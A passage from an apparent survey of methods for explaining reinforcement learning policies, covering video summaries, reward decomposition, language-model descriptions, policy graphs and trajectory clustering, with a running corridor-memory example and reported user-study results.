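Showing the agents in a team separately can also mislead viewers because it hides what the agents do together. Two robots may each use the left-hand door most of the time but seldom use it together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) raises this objection to displays that highlight each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The 20 participants in its study answered questions about coordination better with a summary of the team than with a separate graph for each agent.

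### Adding explanations of single decisions

Clips show what an agent did, and explanations of single actions may indicate what it was responding to. Huber and colleagues combined the two by laying saliency maps over clips of Pac-Man agents. They had trained one agent on the ordinary score, one to care only about power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips, with or without maps. They chose the better agent in three pairs, and for each agent they named the objects that mattered most to its strategy:

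| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Average score for naming objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than random clips on both tasks. Adding maps did not significantly improve scores on either task. With random clips, people who saw maps scored lower on naming objects, but Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement.

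The maps may have helped people describe strategies in their own words. For HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for these descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). It came mainly from people noticing that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues concede that nobody has an independent record of an agent's reasoning, so some of these people may have just repeated what the maps showed.

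Most participants did not mention the heat maps when they justified their answers. Moving heat maps are hard to follow, and some people in the pilot studies misread them. They took widely scattered attention as a sign of a good agent, when it came from an agent that had not yet learned what to look at.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports an attempt by Septon, Huber and colleagues to find something easier to read. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named components, such as speed and safety, and trains the agent to predict each one separately. The Q-value is then a sum:

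Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart of the terms shows which rewards the agent expects from an action. In cell 30 of the corridor, the agent that remembers the cue expects +1.00 from the turn and −0.22 from the 22 steps still to come. A forgetful agent expects 0 from the turn and the same −0.22 from the steps. A viewer could therefore use the bars to tell the two agents apart in a blank cell, where their actions are identical. The bars still would not show which way the agent will turn, or that a cue decides it.

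Septon and colleagues tested the bars with 127 people on a driving task and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two rewards each agent weighted more heavily. The bars significantly improved their answers in both tasks. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with the bars was not significantly better overall than using the bars alone.

Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS may still help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random states and 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone.

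Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the bars too much, since the charts nearly show the answer. Participants in the bar conditions saw still images while the others watched videos, so the format may explain part of the difference. The method also requires training the agent with separate rewards from the start.

### Describing the policy in words

A single sentence could explain the corridor agent: it turns to the side that the cue indicated 50 steps earlier. With clips alone, viewers have to make that connection themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) proposed having a language model write such descriptions from recorded runs, and *From Actions to Words* develops the method further.

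Hand-written rules first turn every observation and action into text, for example that the agent faces a locked door, has a key to its left and moves forward. The language model then receives this text for 50 episodes, with a description of the task, and summarises the agent's behaviour. If the text is too long, the program splits it, and the model summarises each part and then the summaries. A split between the cue and the turn could lose the connection that the corridor requires, because neither part would contain both.

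A fluent summary may describe a strategy that the agent does not have. One precaution is to generate several candidate summaries, ten in the earlier version. Another model converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and the program picks the one whose distance from the average ranks in the middle. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries near the average tend to be vague, while those far from it contain details that apply only to particular situations. This method guards against an unusual error in one candidate, but it does not catch an error that most candidates share, because the program compares them only with each other, not with the record.

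As a check, graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 84% of these experts' points, and the experts endorsed 84% of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half. Every expert who assessed one agent rejected the model's claim that the agent often checked for walls around it.

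But the experts could also miss things. One agent in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, chose its actions uniformly at random. The language model described poor survival strategy, predictable behaviour and a failure to learn from mistakes. None of the six points published from that summary mentions that the agent acts at random, yet the precision score for this agent, 0.93, was the highest of any. A description can match what people see in a video and still misidentify the cause of the behaviour. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

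The user study involved 192 people and three agents that had to unlock a door. One agent acted at random, and another could see only nearby cells. Participants read a description or watched a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary, then picked the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance. Neither format led for all three agents, and the differences between the groups were not significant for any of them. The study can't rule out moderate differences, but it gives no evidence that text helps people recognise an agent better than a video summary does.

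### Scoring a description against the data

Asking experts is slow, and they see only a sample of the agent's behaviour. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations automatically by turning their text into rules and running the rules. An explanation might answer when an agent will tilt a phone mast's antenna upwards by listing conditions such as low throughput and weak signal. A language model only translates the question into a database query. The program then groups the matching states into clusters, finds the conditions common to each cluster, and writes them out with a fixed template. When Terra and colleagues had language models write this text from the data instead, the models left out information and made mistakes.

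Each condition then becomes a rule, weighted by how often the agent took the action when the condition held. In a new state, the program adds up the weights for each action and picks the highest, using the nearest condition if none applies. This allows several measurements:

- the share of recorded states that no condition covers
- the number of conditions listed under more than one action
- how often the rules choose the same action as the agent
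- the reward the rules earn when they control the environment themselves.

How often rules match an agent's actions can be a poor guide to how much reward they earn. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions but averaged only 17% of the highest reward recorded. In the antenna task, rules that matched 80% of actions earned a reward of 10.10, while simpler rules that matched 70% earned 10.88, close to the original agent's 11.08.

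The corridor shows why a single score is not enough. The description "go forward, and turn left at the junction" predicts 99% of the agent's actions, but as a policy it gets an average return of −0.51 instead of 0.49. A fuller description would list the junction under both "turn left" and "turn right". This would raise the count of repeated conditions, a sign that the description is missing something.

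This scoring needs text that links conditions to actions. We could use it to test the claim that an agent turns towards the nearest key, but to test a claim that the agent is "focused" or "adaptable", we would first have to define those words.

### Liking a summary and understanding the agent

Participants in the study reported in *From Actions to Words* rated the text higher than the clips on all eight scales, and 75.5% chose it as the better account of the agent. They were also more confident when using the text to identify the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate. One participant liked that it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model was given only observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the summary was the model's inference, which readers can't easily tell from an observation.

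DISAGREEMENTS greatly improved people's choices in Frogger without making them more satisfied or confident. Reward bars also led to better answers than videos, but not to higher ratings. Ratings and performance did rise together when Huber and colleagues replaced random clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and asked about strategies, so satisfaction is not always misleading.

The tests of understanding measure different things. When viewers choose between agents, one odd clip can decide their choice, as in Frogger. Naming an agent's priorities requires more knowledge of its policy, but not knowledge of what the agent will do next. Lage and colleagues asked people to predict single actions, and even with the better-matched HIV summary, people were wrong more than half the time. None of these studies asked anyone to predict what an agent would do over its next hundred steps.

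## Grouping states and drawing the policy as a graph

A policy graph is a map of an agent's behaviour that a person could use to forecast its next hundred steps. Its nodes are abstract states, and its arrows show the probabilities of moving between them. The reader finds the agent's present situation on the graph and follows the arrows. The forecast's accuracy depends largely on which states the designer grouped into each node.

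### When two states count as one

The simplest rule is to group states that look alike. The groups are then easy to describe, but two almost identical game screens can require opposite actions, as Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box*. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver refills the air supply, while surfacing without one costs a life.

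Another rule is to group states that produce similar activity in the hidden layers of the agent's network. These groups reflect distinctions that the network learned to make, but someone has to work out afterwards what the members of each group have in common.

For forecasting, we would ideally group states from which the agent will act the same way from then on. In the corridor task, agents in cells 30 and 31 both walk forward now, but one will turn a step before the other. Two agents in cell 30 that remember different cues will turn in different directions. If we apply this rule strictly, each of the 102 combinations of position and cue becomes its own group, and the graph is no smaller than the task. Practical methods therefore use a looser rule.

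### Groups in the network's activity

Zahavy and colleagues studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the Q-value of every action from the last few frames of a game. They trained the networks on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man, and recorded 120,000 game states with the activity of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to arrange the states on a map so that states with similar activity tended to be close together. To see what the states in each region had in common, they coloured the map by features such as the ball's position and looked at the game screens.

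In Breakout, they found a set of clusters in which the agent digs a tunnel on the left side of the wall. The agent stays in these clusters until the tunnel is finished, then moves to clusters in which it tries to keep the ball above the wall. This pattern describes ordinary play, so it is compatible with the results Atrey and colleagues got when they moved the tunnel. The maps also revealed weaknesses in the Seaquest agent, which never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, although the game's large bonus requires six.

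Reading such a map by hand is slow, so Zahavy and colleagues also built a graph automatically. They modified K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K cluster centres, to also consider the states just before and after each point. This favours clusters that correspond to continuous stretches of play. Each arrow in the graph represents everything the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching the next, however many steps that takes. They used 15 to 25 clusters because larger graphs were too hard to analyse and smaller ones were too simple.

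They then tested whether the graph could warn that a run was going badly. They estimated one set of arrows from the best of 100 runs and another from the worst, and stopped following a new run as soon as its moves looked more like those of the worst runs than the best. The remaining runs scored 36% more in Breakout than the average of all 60 test runs, 20% more in Seaquest and 4.7% more in Pac-Man. These gains came from leaving out the flagged runs, not from better play, but they show that the graph contained useful information about failure in at least two of the games.

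### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso wanted a method that would group states and identify what each group's members share without a person's help. Their Abstract Policy Graph uses a function that maps every state to a group, or abstract state. The graph is a Markov chain over these abstract states, so each one has fixed probabilities for which abstract state the agent will be in after its next action. Ideally, two states belong to the same group if the agent starting from either one would take the same actions, with about the same probabilities, at every future step.

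Checking this would require working out the future from every state. Topin and Veloso use the state's value V(s) instead, which is the return the agent expects from that state under its policy. They reason that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures. The construction then runs as follows:

1. Take recorded transitions and discard those in which the current policy would have acted differently.
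2. Sort the rest into groups by the action taken.
3. In every group, compute how much each feature of the state affects the value.
4. Find the feature with the largest effect in any group, and split that group into the states that have the feature and those that don't.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no effect is larger than a threshold ε.
6. Draw an arrow from group i to group j, labelled with the share of transitions from i that end in j.

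For a feature f that is either 0 or 1, the effect in step 3 is

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states with f = 0 and f = 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that these states make up. Suppose that states with a key have an average value of −2 and states without one −6. If half the group has the key, the effect has a size of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and with ε = 1 the algorithm splits the group. If only one state in a hundred lacks the key, the effect is about 0.4 and the group stays whole. A rare situation can therefore disappear into a larger group even when it matters a lot.

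The features have to be binary so that splitting on one makes it constant in both halves, and the algorithm never has to consider it there again. Somebody has to convert a quantity such as speed into yes-or-no features first, although the policy can still use the original number. With binary features, each group can be described exactly by its action and the feature values that the splits fixed. The running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions times the square of the number of features, because each transition goes through at most one split per feature, and the algorithm recomputes the effect of every feature at each split.

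Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, a task they designed in which an agent makes an item that may require other items first. With 15 possible items, the task has 32,768 states. Given 10% of the non-terminal states, the method correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a state more than 93% of the time, and given 80%, it did so 98.7% of the time. Its predictions of future actions were consistently correct when making an item always had the same result. When the result was partly random, predictions became steadily less accurate for actions further in the future. As the task grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

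These results come from a task that suits the method. The task's features are already binary, and Topin and Veloso computed the values exactly instead of estimating them with a neural network. The agent loses one point for every step before the last, so the value reflects how many steps remain, which is a good indication of what the agent still has to do.

In the corridor, value is a poor measure of how similar two states are. An agent in cell 30 expects a return of 0.78 whichever cue it saw. Even if we add the cue to every state as a feature, it has no effect on the value, so the algorithm never splits the corridor by cue. Topin and Veloso's ideal definition would separate states with different cues, since the agent will turn a different way for each. They note that the algorithm would also work with other measures of similarity.

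### Nodes that people can read

A list of features may mean little to someone who did not build the agent. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, proposed a method called CAPS that labels each node in plain English. It does not need binary features. From at most 500 recorded steps, it clusters states using a decision tree that learns to tell the real data from artificial points scattered evenly among them. Cutting the tree higher or lower gives a coarser or finer graph. The program chooses the cut that minimises

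value error + average action entropy + λ × number of nodes

The value error measures how well the graph's arrows reproduce the agent's value estimates. The entropy measures how uncertain the agent's action is within a node, and λ sets the penalty for a large graph.

To label the nodes, the user supplies short descriptions such as "at the bottom" or "moving right slowly", each with a test that a program can run. A node's label includes each description that holds in more than a set share of the node's states. An earlier method required a description to hold in all of them, and Liu and colleagues found that this method often produced no label. The looser rule can produce vague labels. For example, one node's label in Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, describes the pole as standing up and the cart as moving either left or right.

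Liu and colleagues tested the graphs with 163 online workers on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock to build enough speed to climb a hill. Each participant saw a picture of the car and either one of three graphs or no graph. Those with a graph picked the node that matched the picture, and everyone predicted the agent's next action.

| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
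|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

This is strong evidence that labels help, but weak evidence that CAPS groups states better. Topin and Veloso's graph had no labels and Zahavy and colleagues' had pictures, so participants may have failed simply because they could not tell what the nodes meant. The study also used only three pictures, which the researchers chose by hand. In a separate test, they measured how often each graph's predicted action matched the one the agent took. CAPS matched or beat the other two methods in four of five tasks.

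Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object that writing descriptions for every task is laborious. They also find it circular to group states by the agent's action and then explain the action by the group. Their method groups states by which features the policy relies on. A neural network sorts the states into groups and gives each feature a weight g between 0 and 1. It then mixes the real state s with the state s₀ in which the task starts:

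ŝ = g × s + (1 − g) × s₀

A weight of 0 replaces the feature with its starting value, and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Training keeps the weights low while ensuring that the policy acts on ŝ almost as it does on s. In Mountain Car, for example, one group consists of states in which the policy accelerates left because of the car's velocity, whatever its position. The weights are also near zero wherever the agent happens to act as it does at the start, so they should be interpreted with some care.

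To check whether the groups capture the agent's behaviour, Bekkemoen and Langseth gave each group a single action and let the groups play in place of the policy. They did the same for groups that they had formed with K-means from other information. These are the average returns, with the number of groups in brackets:

| Task | Original policy | Grouped by state features | By value | By hidden-layer activity | By ASAP |
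|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (5) | −114 | −200 | −200 | −114 | −133 |
| Cart Pole (5) | 500 | 44 | 9 | 201 | 500 |
| Acrobot (10) | −73 | −500 | −500 | −89 | −96 |
| Flappy Bird (11) | 480 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 458 |
| Swimmer (10) | 306 | 51 | 14 | 310 | 338 |

Grouping states by how they look failed in all five tasks, while grouping them by the network's activity worked well in three. Grouping by value did worst, although this did not test Topin and Veloso's method, which separates the actions first. Only ASAP came reasonably close to the original policy in every task. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups after inspecting several runs by hand, which probably favoured ASAP. In Swimmer, ASAP's groups scored higher than the original policy, so they did not reproduce it exactly. Bekkemoen and Langseth did not test whether the weights help people, and ASAP needs states with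 a small number of meaningful features.

### Places the agent passes through

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* groups states that the policy is likely to move between, whether or not it takes the same action in each. It gives each possible move a length of −log p, where p is the move's probability under the policy. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. The method groups states joined by short paths into meta-states. Within each meta-state, it picks out strategic states, which lie on many of the likely paths out of the group.

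In a gridworld with four rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. Grouping the same positions by action instead produced groups that were each spread over several rooms. An instruction like "go to the door" is also easier to follow than a list of the squares where the agent moves up.

In the corridor, this rule would keep the two cues apart if the cue were part of the state. No path would lead from a run with a left cue to a run with a right one, so the states would fall into two unconnected halves. Values can't separate the halves, because both are equally good for the agent.

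The researchers tested the method with 32 people, who judged whether an explanation described a Pac-Man agent trained to eat food or one trained to hunt the ghost. Participants were right significantly more often with strategic states than with rules from a decision tree (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the others. But choosing between two known goals is easier than forecasting behaviour. In the larger games, the method mapped only the states within six or eight moves of the current one, because the full set was too large.

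### What, how and why

A graph can show where the door is without showing whether the agent is going there. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues added goals to the graph in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) so that people could ask about them. Their method needs only observations of the agent, not access to its network or reward. A person defines the nodes with yes-or-no descriptions, then lists desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and an action to take in them, such as handing over soup when standing at the serving counter.

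The intention I_d(s) is the probability, according to the graph, that an agent in state s will go on to fulfil the desire. It is a sum over all paths from s to a state where the agent could do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

This allows the program to answer three kinds of question:

- **What does the agent intend to do?** The program lists the desires whose intention is above a chosen level, called the commitment threshold.
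- **How will it do it?** The program repeatedly moves to the next node with the highest intention, and lists the actions along the way.
- **Why did it take this action?** The program calculates how much the action is expected to raise an intention.

One test of this method used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In one state, an agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The program's output is that the agent intends, with a probability of 0.82, to serve soup, and that it will do so by taking the soup, moving right, moving down and handing the soup over.

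With a commitment threshold of 0.5, one agent had at least one intention 77% of the time, and the graph gave a 91% chance that it would be fulfilled. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game. Lowering the threshold would account for more of their behaviour, but the answers would be wrong more often. Periods without any intention can also be informative. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that one agent, which had no intention for about 80 steps, was waiting for its partner to pass a plate.

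The "intention" number is a forecast of whether the agent will fulfil a desire, and does not show that the agent is pursuing a goal. Even an agent that acted at random had intentions in a few states, because almost anything it did there would eventually fulfil a desire. The number is also calculated only for desires that somebody thought to list.

### When the agent remembers

All these graphs rely on the Markov assumption that the next node depends only on the present one, however the agent got there. Suppose we group the states of the corridor by what the agent sees. This gives four nodes: left cue, right cue, blank cell and junction. If we record an agent that remembers the cue, the arrows are:

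- from either cue to a blank cell, with probability 1
- from a blank cell to another blank cell, with probability 48/49
- from a blank cell to the junction, with probability 1/49
- from the junction to a left turn or a right turn, with probability 1/2 each.

In the graph, the agent seems to choose at random at the junction, although the cue fully determines its turn. Each arrow is accurate by itself, since half of all turns are to the left. But together the arrows imply that half of the runs that begin with a left cue end with a right turn, which never happens. If we used the graph as a policy, its average return would be −0.51 instead of 0.49.

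Grouping can break the Markov assumption even for an agent without memory. Zahavy and colleagues note that a nearly deterministic agent appears to choose at random when one group contains several states that lead to different places. The blank cells show a milder version. The graph gives a 19% chance of leaving them within ten steps, whereas the agent always takes 49 steps. We could correct that by adding the agent's position to the nodes, but this would not fix the junction, where the two situations differ only in the agent's memory.

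The intentions are wrong for the same reason. In every blank cell, the graph gives each turn an intention of 0.5, when the true probabilities are 1 and 0. With any commitment threshold above 0.5, the program would report that the agent intends neither turn.

One remedy is to include some history, so that a node stands for the last few observations instead of only the present one. The cue lies 50 steps before the junction, so the history has to be long:

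| What defines a node | Number of nodes | Turn shown at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| The present observation | 4 | 50/50 |
| The last 2 observations | 6 | 50/50 |
| The last 10 observations | 22 | 50/50 |
| The last 50 observations | 101 | 50/50 |
| The last 51 observations | 102 | Depends on the cue |
| The present observation and the cue | 6 | Depends on the cue |

The extra nodes don't improve the forecast of the turn until the history reaches back to the cue. The corridor also needs unusually few nodes, because its cells are blank. If someone painted each of the 49 blank cells red or blue at random for every run, the agent could arrive at the junction with about 10¹⁵ different histories, though it would still need to remember only one bit.

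The method in the last row of the table takes much less work, but it requires us to know which fact the agent remembers. Zahavy and colleagues knew this in a gridworld where an agent fetches a ball and returns by the same route. When they grouped positions alone, the outward and return journeys overlapped. Adding one bit for whether the agent had reached the ball separated them. When nobody knows what to add, the agent's hidden state is a natural place to look. Lambrechts and colleagues' results suggest that the hidden state contains the cue but mixes it with the agent's position, so clusters of hidden states might reflect position instead. Researchers have also grouped entire runs, and converted the hidden state into a machine with explicit memory states.

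### Few nodes or accurate arrows

Adding detail to the nodes, even the right detail, makes the graph larger and harder to read and leaves fewer observations for each arrow. The 500 steps that CAPS uses would cover about ten runs of the corridor, which is an average of about five visits to each of the 102 nodes.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured the trade-off in Overcooked. Their simplest nodes described what the agent held, the state of the pots and the way to each object. The most detailed nodes also described what the agent's partner held and where the partner stood. For one agent, the extra detail reduced the uncertainty about its next action from 1.46 to 1.31 bits, but raised the uncertainty about which node would follow that action from 0.52 to 0.90 bits. The simple graph was therefore better by total uncertainty. But when the researchers used each graph to choose the agent's actions,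 the detailed graph scored 7 points below the original score of about 251, while the simple graph scored 61 points below it.

The difference was greater in a kitchen where the two cooks had to pass things over a counter. The original agents scored 108 points on average, and the simple graph scored none. Adding what the partner held made no difference. Adding where the partner stood raised the score to the original level, although it reduced uncertainty about the next action only from 1.70 to 1.65 bits.

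An average over all situations can hide a distinction that matters in only a few of them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a traffic light that earns a reward only for going up on green. It always goes left on yellow, and on red it randomly picks any direction except up. Merging green with yellow gives a lower average uncertainty about the next action than merging yellow with red. But if yellow shows half the time and green 5% of the time, the merged node goes up only once in eleven visits, so it misses most of the reward. The four-node graph of the corridor has the same fault. Its average uncertainty over a run is nearly perfect, at 1/51 of a bit, but it turns the wrong way half the time.

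## Clustering trajectories and segments of behaviour

A policy graph built from single moments loses the link between the corridor's cue and the turn, but a whole run contains both. So we can group runs, or segments of them, and describe an agent by the kinds of run it produces, such as "sees left, turns left". Researchers have used such groups to trace an agent's decisions to its training data, label its behaviour step by step, find its mistakes and choose between policies.

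### From recorded runs to named clusters

Most of these methods begin with an encoder, which turns each run into a fixed-length list of numbers. A distance then measures how different two runs are, and an algorithm groups the runs that lie close together. Finally, someone picks a run to represent each group, watches a few others, and names the group.

The encoder settles much of the result in advance. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, used neural networks that read a run and output a vector e for every observation o, action a and reward r. They represented a run of T steps by the average of these vectors:

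t = (1/3T) Σ (e_o + e_a + e_r)

Averaging the vectors from all steps in a run makes long and short runs comparable, but it dilutes brief events. In a run of 300 steps, an event lasting 3 steps gets only 1% of the weight.

Averaging can also hide a relationship between two events. Suppose we record one corridor agent that remembers the cue and one that forgets it, and each vector describes only its own observation or action. The averages then differ by which cue appeared and which way the agent turned, so the runs sit at the four corners of a rectangle. With two clusters, K-means splits the runs by whichever difference is larger. It can't separate correct turns from wrong ones, because each of those groups occupies two opposite corners and both have the same centre. Including the reward, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, adds a difference between correct and wrong turns. Which of the three differences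 determines the split then depends on how large the encoder makes each one.

The PG-Kmeans algorithm, from *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clusters runs without measuring distances between vectors. It trains an imitation policy for each cluster, moves each run to the cluster whose policy would most likely have produced it, and repeats. Runs that look different can then share a cluster if one rule explains them. In the corridor, the rule "follow the cue" covers both left and right turns, but an imitation policy needs memory to learn it. If the policy receives only the current observation, the best two clusters are "always turns left" and "always turns right", so one agent's runs appear to come from two agents.

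### Tracing decisions to training runs

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs without acting in the environment itself. Deshmukh and colleagues wanted to find which of those runs had led the agent to a particular decision. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of runs whose removal from the training data changes the action. There are far too many sets to try, so they remove one cluster at a time:

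1. Encode the runs and cluster them with X-means, a version of K-means that chooses the number of clusters itself.
2. For each cluster, retrain the agent on all the other runs, with the same settings and initial weights.
3. In the state that needs explaining, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's.
4. If several tie, choose the cluster whose removal changes the data least. To measure this, combine the vectors of all the runs into one, do the same for the runs that remain, and compare the two.
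5. Show the user the three runs in that cluster that best match the situation.

Deshmukh and colleagues grouped 60 gridworld runs into ten clusters. Removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states. Three clusters accounted for all the attributions, and the researchers found that the influential clusters contained information about reaching goals and avoiding lava. Some of the runs offered as explanations passed far from the agent's position.

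The results for Seaquest, the submarine game, are harder to interpret. Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 recorded trajectories into 30-step pieces, which formed eight clusters. The table lists these by how much their removal changed the data, on a scale where the largest change is 1:

| Cluster removed | Change in the data | Actions changed | Expected return from the start | Share of attributions |
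|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86 | – |
| 5 | 0.20 | 93% | 87 | 31% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 92% | 89 | 26% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 92% | 51 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 90% | 58 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 92% | 71 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 94% | 3 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 90% | 58 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 92% | 67 | 4% |

Removing any one cluster changed about nine in ten actions, so action changes hardly distinguish the clusters. The attributions instead follow the tie-breaker closely, and most go to the clusters whose removal changes the data least. Clusters 5 and 7 received 57% of the attributions, although the agent's estimate of its reward was slightly higher without either one. Cluster 3, without which that estimate was almost zero, received 3%.

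Many of the changed actions may also have little to do with what a cluster contains. Several moves in Seaquest are often equally good, so two agents trained on slightly different data may choose different ones. Removing the same number of runs at random would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the gridworld to pick the run that best explained an action. 70% of the time, they chose a run that the method had attributed the action to, over a random run and one from another cluster. In a second task, they marked every run they considered relevant. Nine people marked one of the two attributed runs, but the other was marked about as often as a random run. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people can overlook what drives an agent, but the study can't rule out the equally possible explanation that the attribution was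 wrong. The approach has still spread. *TREX* (2026), for example, uses trajectories to explain agents with several objectives.

### Labelling segments within a run

A single game of Seaquest includes shooting, dodging and surfacing for air, so attributing a decision to a whole game explains little. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Deshmukh and colleagues' method in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The objection applies only partly, because Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut the longer recordings into pieces. But those pieces had a fixed length, so one could begin halfway through one behaviour and end halfway through another. Rishav and colleagues instead use the data to find where each behaviour begins and ends.

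The encoder reads the states and actions up to the present step and produces a vector. The program replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes, a technique called vector quantisation. The list has 16 codes for a small gridworld and 128 each for Seaquest and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A decoder has to predict the next states from the codes, so the codes must retain information about where the agent is heading.

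Because a code also depends on what came before, two instances of the same behaviour may receive different codes. The program therefore merges codes into larger groups. It links codes i and j with a strength of

w_ij = Count(i→j) + λ‖c_i − c_j‖²

where the first term is how often code j follows code i, and the second is the squared distance between their vectors. Rishav and colleagues intend the second term to group similar codes. As they print the formula, it does the reverse, since a larger distance makes the link stronger, so their program presumably inverts the distance. Spectral clustering then divides the graph where the links are weak. It chooses the number of groups from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each group is a behaviour, and a segment lasts as long as the agent's codes stay in one group.

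In Seaquest this produced ten behaviours, including moving left, filling up with oxygen and getting killed. But three have the same name, "exploration variety", and a fourth is a "transition stage". In the gridworld, seven of the twelve behaviours are some kind of exploration or transition. Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration clusters to the use of recordings from partly trained agents.

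To explain an action, one method trains an imitation model on each behaviour and picks the behaviour whose model makes the prediction closest to what the agent did. This takes much less computation than retraining the agent for every cluster, but it shows only which behaviour the action resembles, not what caused it. A model trained on "moving left" will match almost any move to the left, and a user who sees a submarine move left learns little from that label.

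In the published version of the paper, which covers four environments, Rishav and colleagues report that their method beat trajectory-level baselines on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. The greater coherence is unsurprising, because a short segment is less likely to mix behaviours than a long run. People's preferences are weak evidence that they understood the agent better, as the studies of text and video summaries showed. The fidelity result is more relevant to whether the explanations are correct.

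Researchers also use segments to train robots. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) uses vector quantisation to divide long recordings into general skills, then refines these by clustering. Training a robot on such segments tests whether they are useful for learning, but people may still find useful segments hard to name.

### Finding a policy's mistakes

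A cluster can help with diagnosis when its members start alike and end differently. Remman and Lekkas (2024) looked for such cases in Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They changed the reward to −1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal, so a higher total means a faster run.

They ran a trained policy from 100 starting points and recorded the 64 values in the last hidden layer of its network at every step. After reducing these to 13 dimensions, they applied TRACLUS, which cuts each path wherever its direction changes sharply and groups the resulting line segments by position, length and angle. They then plotted the clusters by the car's position and speed.

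Remman and Lekkas focused on the region where the car has just enough energy, or slightly too little, to climb straight to the goal. Two runs from this region began in the same cluster, accelerating right as if to climb directly, but one soon reversed to gain more speed. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the policy had misjudged the car's energy, so they forced the car to accelerate left on the first step instead. This raised the total reward from 17 to 22, meaning the car arrived five steps sooner. In another cluster, where the car switched direction early, forcing the first three actions to the right raised the reward from 37 to 41.

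These tests are better evidence than a plausible name for a cluster, because a wrong diagnosis would probably have left the reward unchanged or lowered it. But they confirm a mistake at only two starting points, not throughout either cluster. Remman and Lekkas used their own knowledge of the task to choose where to look and what to change, and they acknowledge that this knowledge alone could have revealed the mistakes. Trying the same changes at starting points in unremarkable clusters would show whether the clusters had helped.

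### Choosing among many policies

Sometimes people need to understand a whole collection of policies. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives a separate reward for each goal, such as speed and safety. Training produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, and someone has to choose among them. If one policy in the set does better than another on one goal, it does worse on at least one other goal.

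Grouping policies with similar returns shortens the list but can hide differences in behaviour, as Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) show in *Navigating Trade-offs*. They trained 12 policies for driving on a motorway, with rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying in the right-hand lane. They clustered the policies by average return on each objective, then again by behaviour, which they represented by the five most important states according to HIGHLIGHTS.

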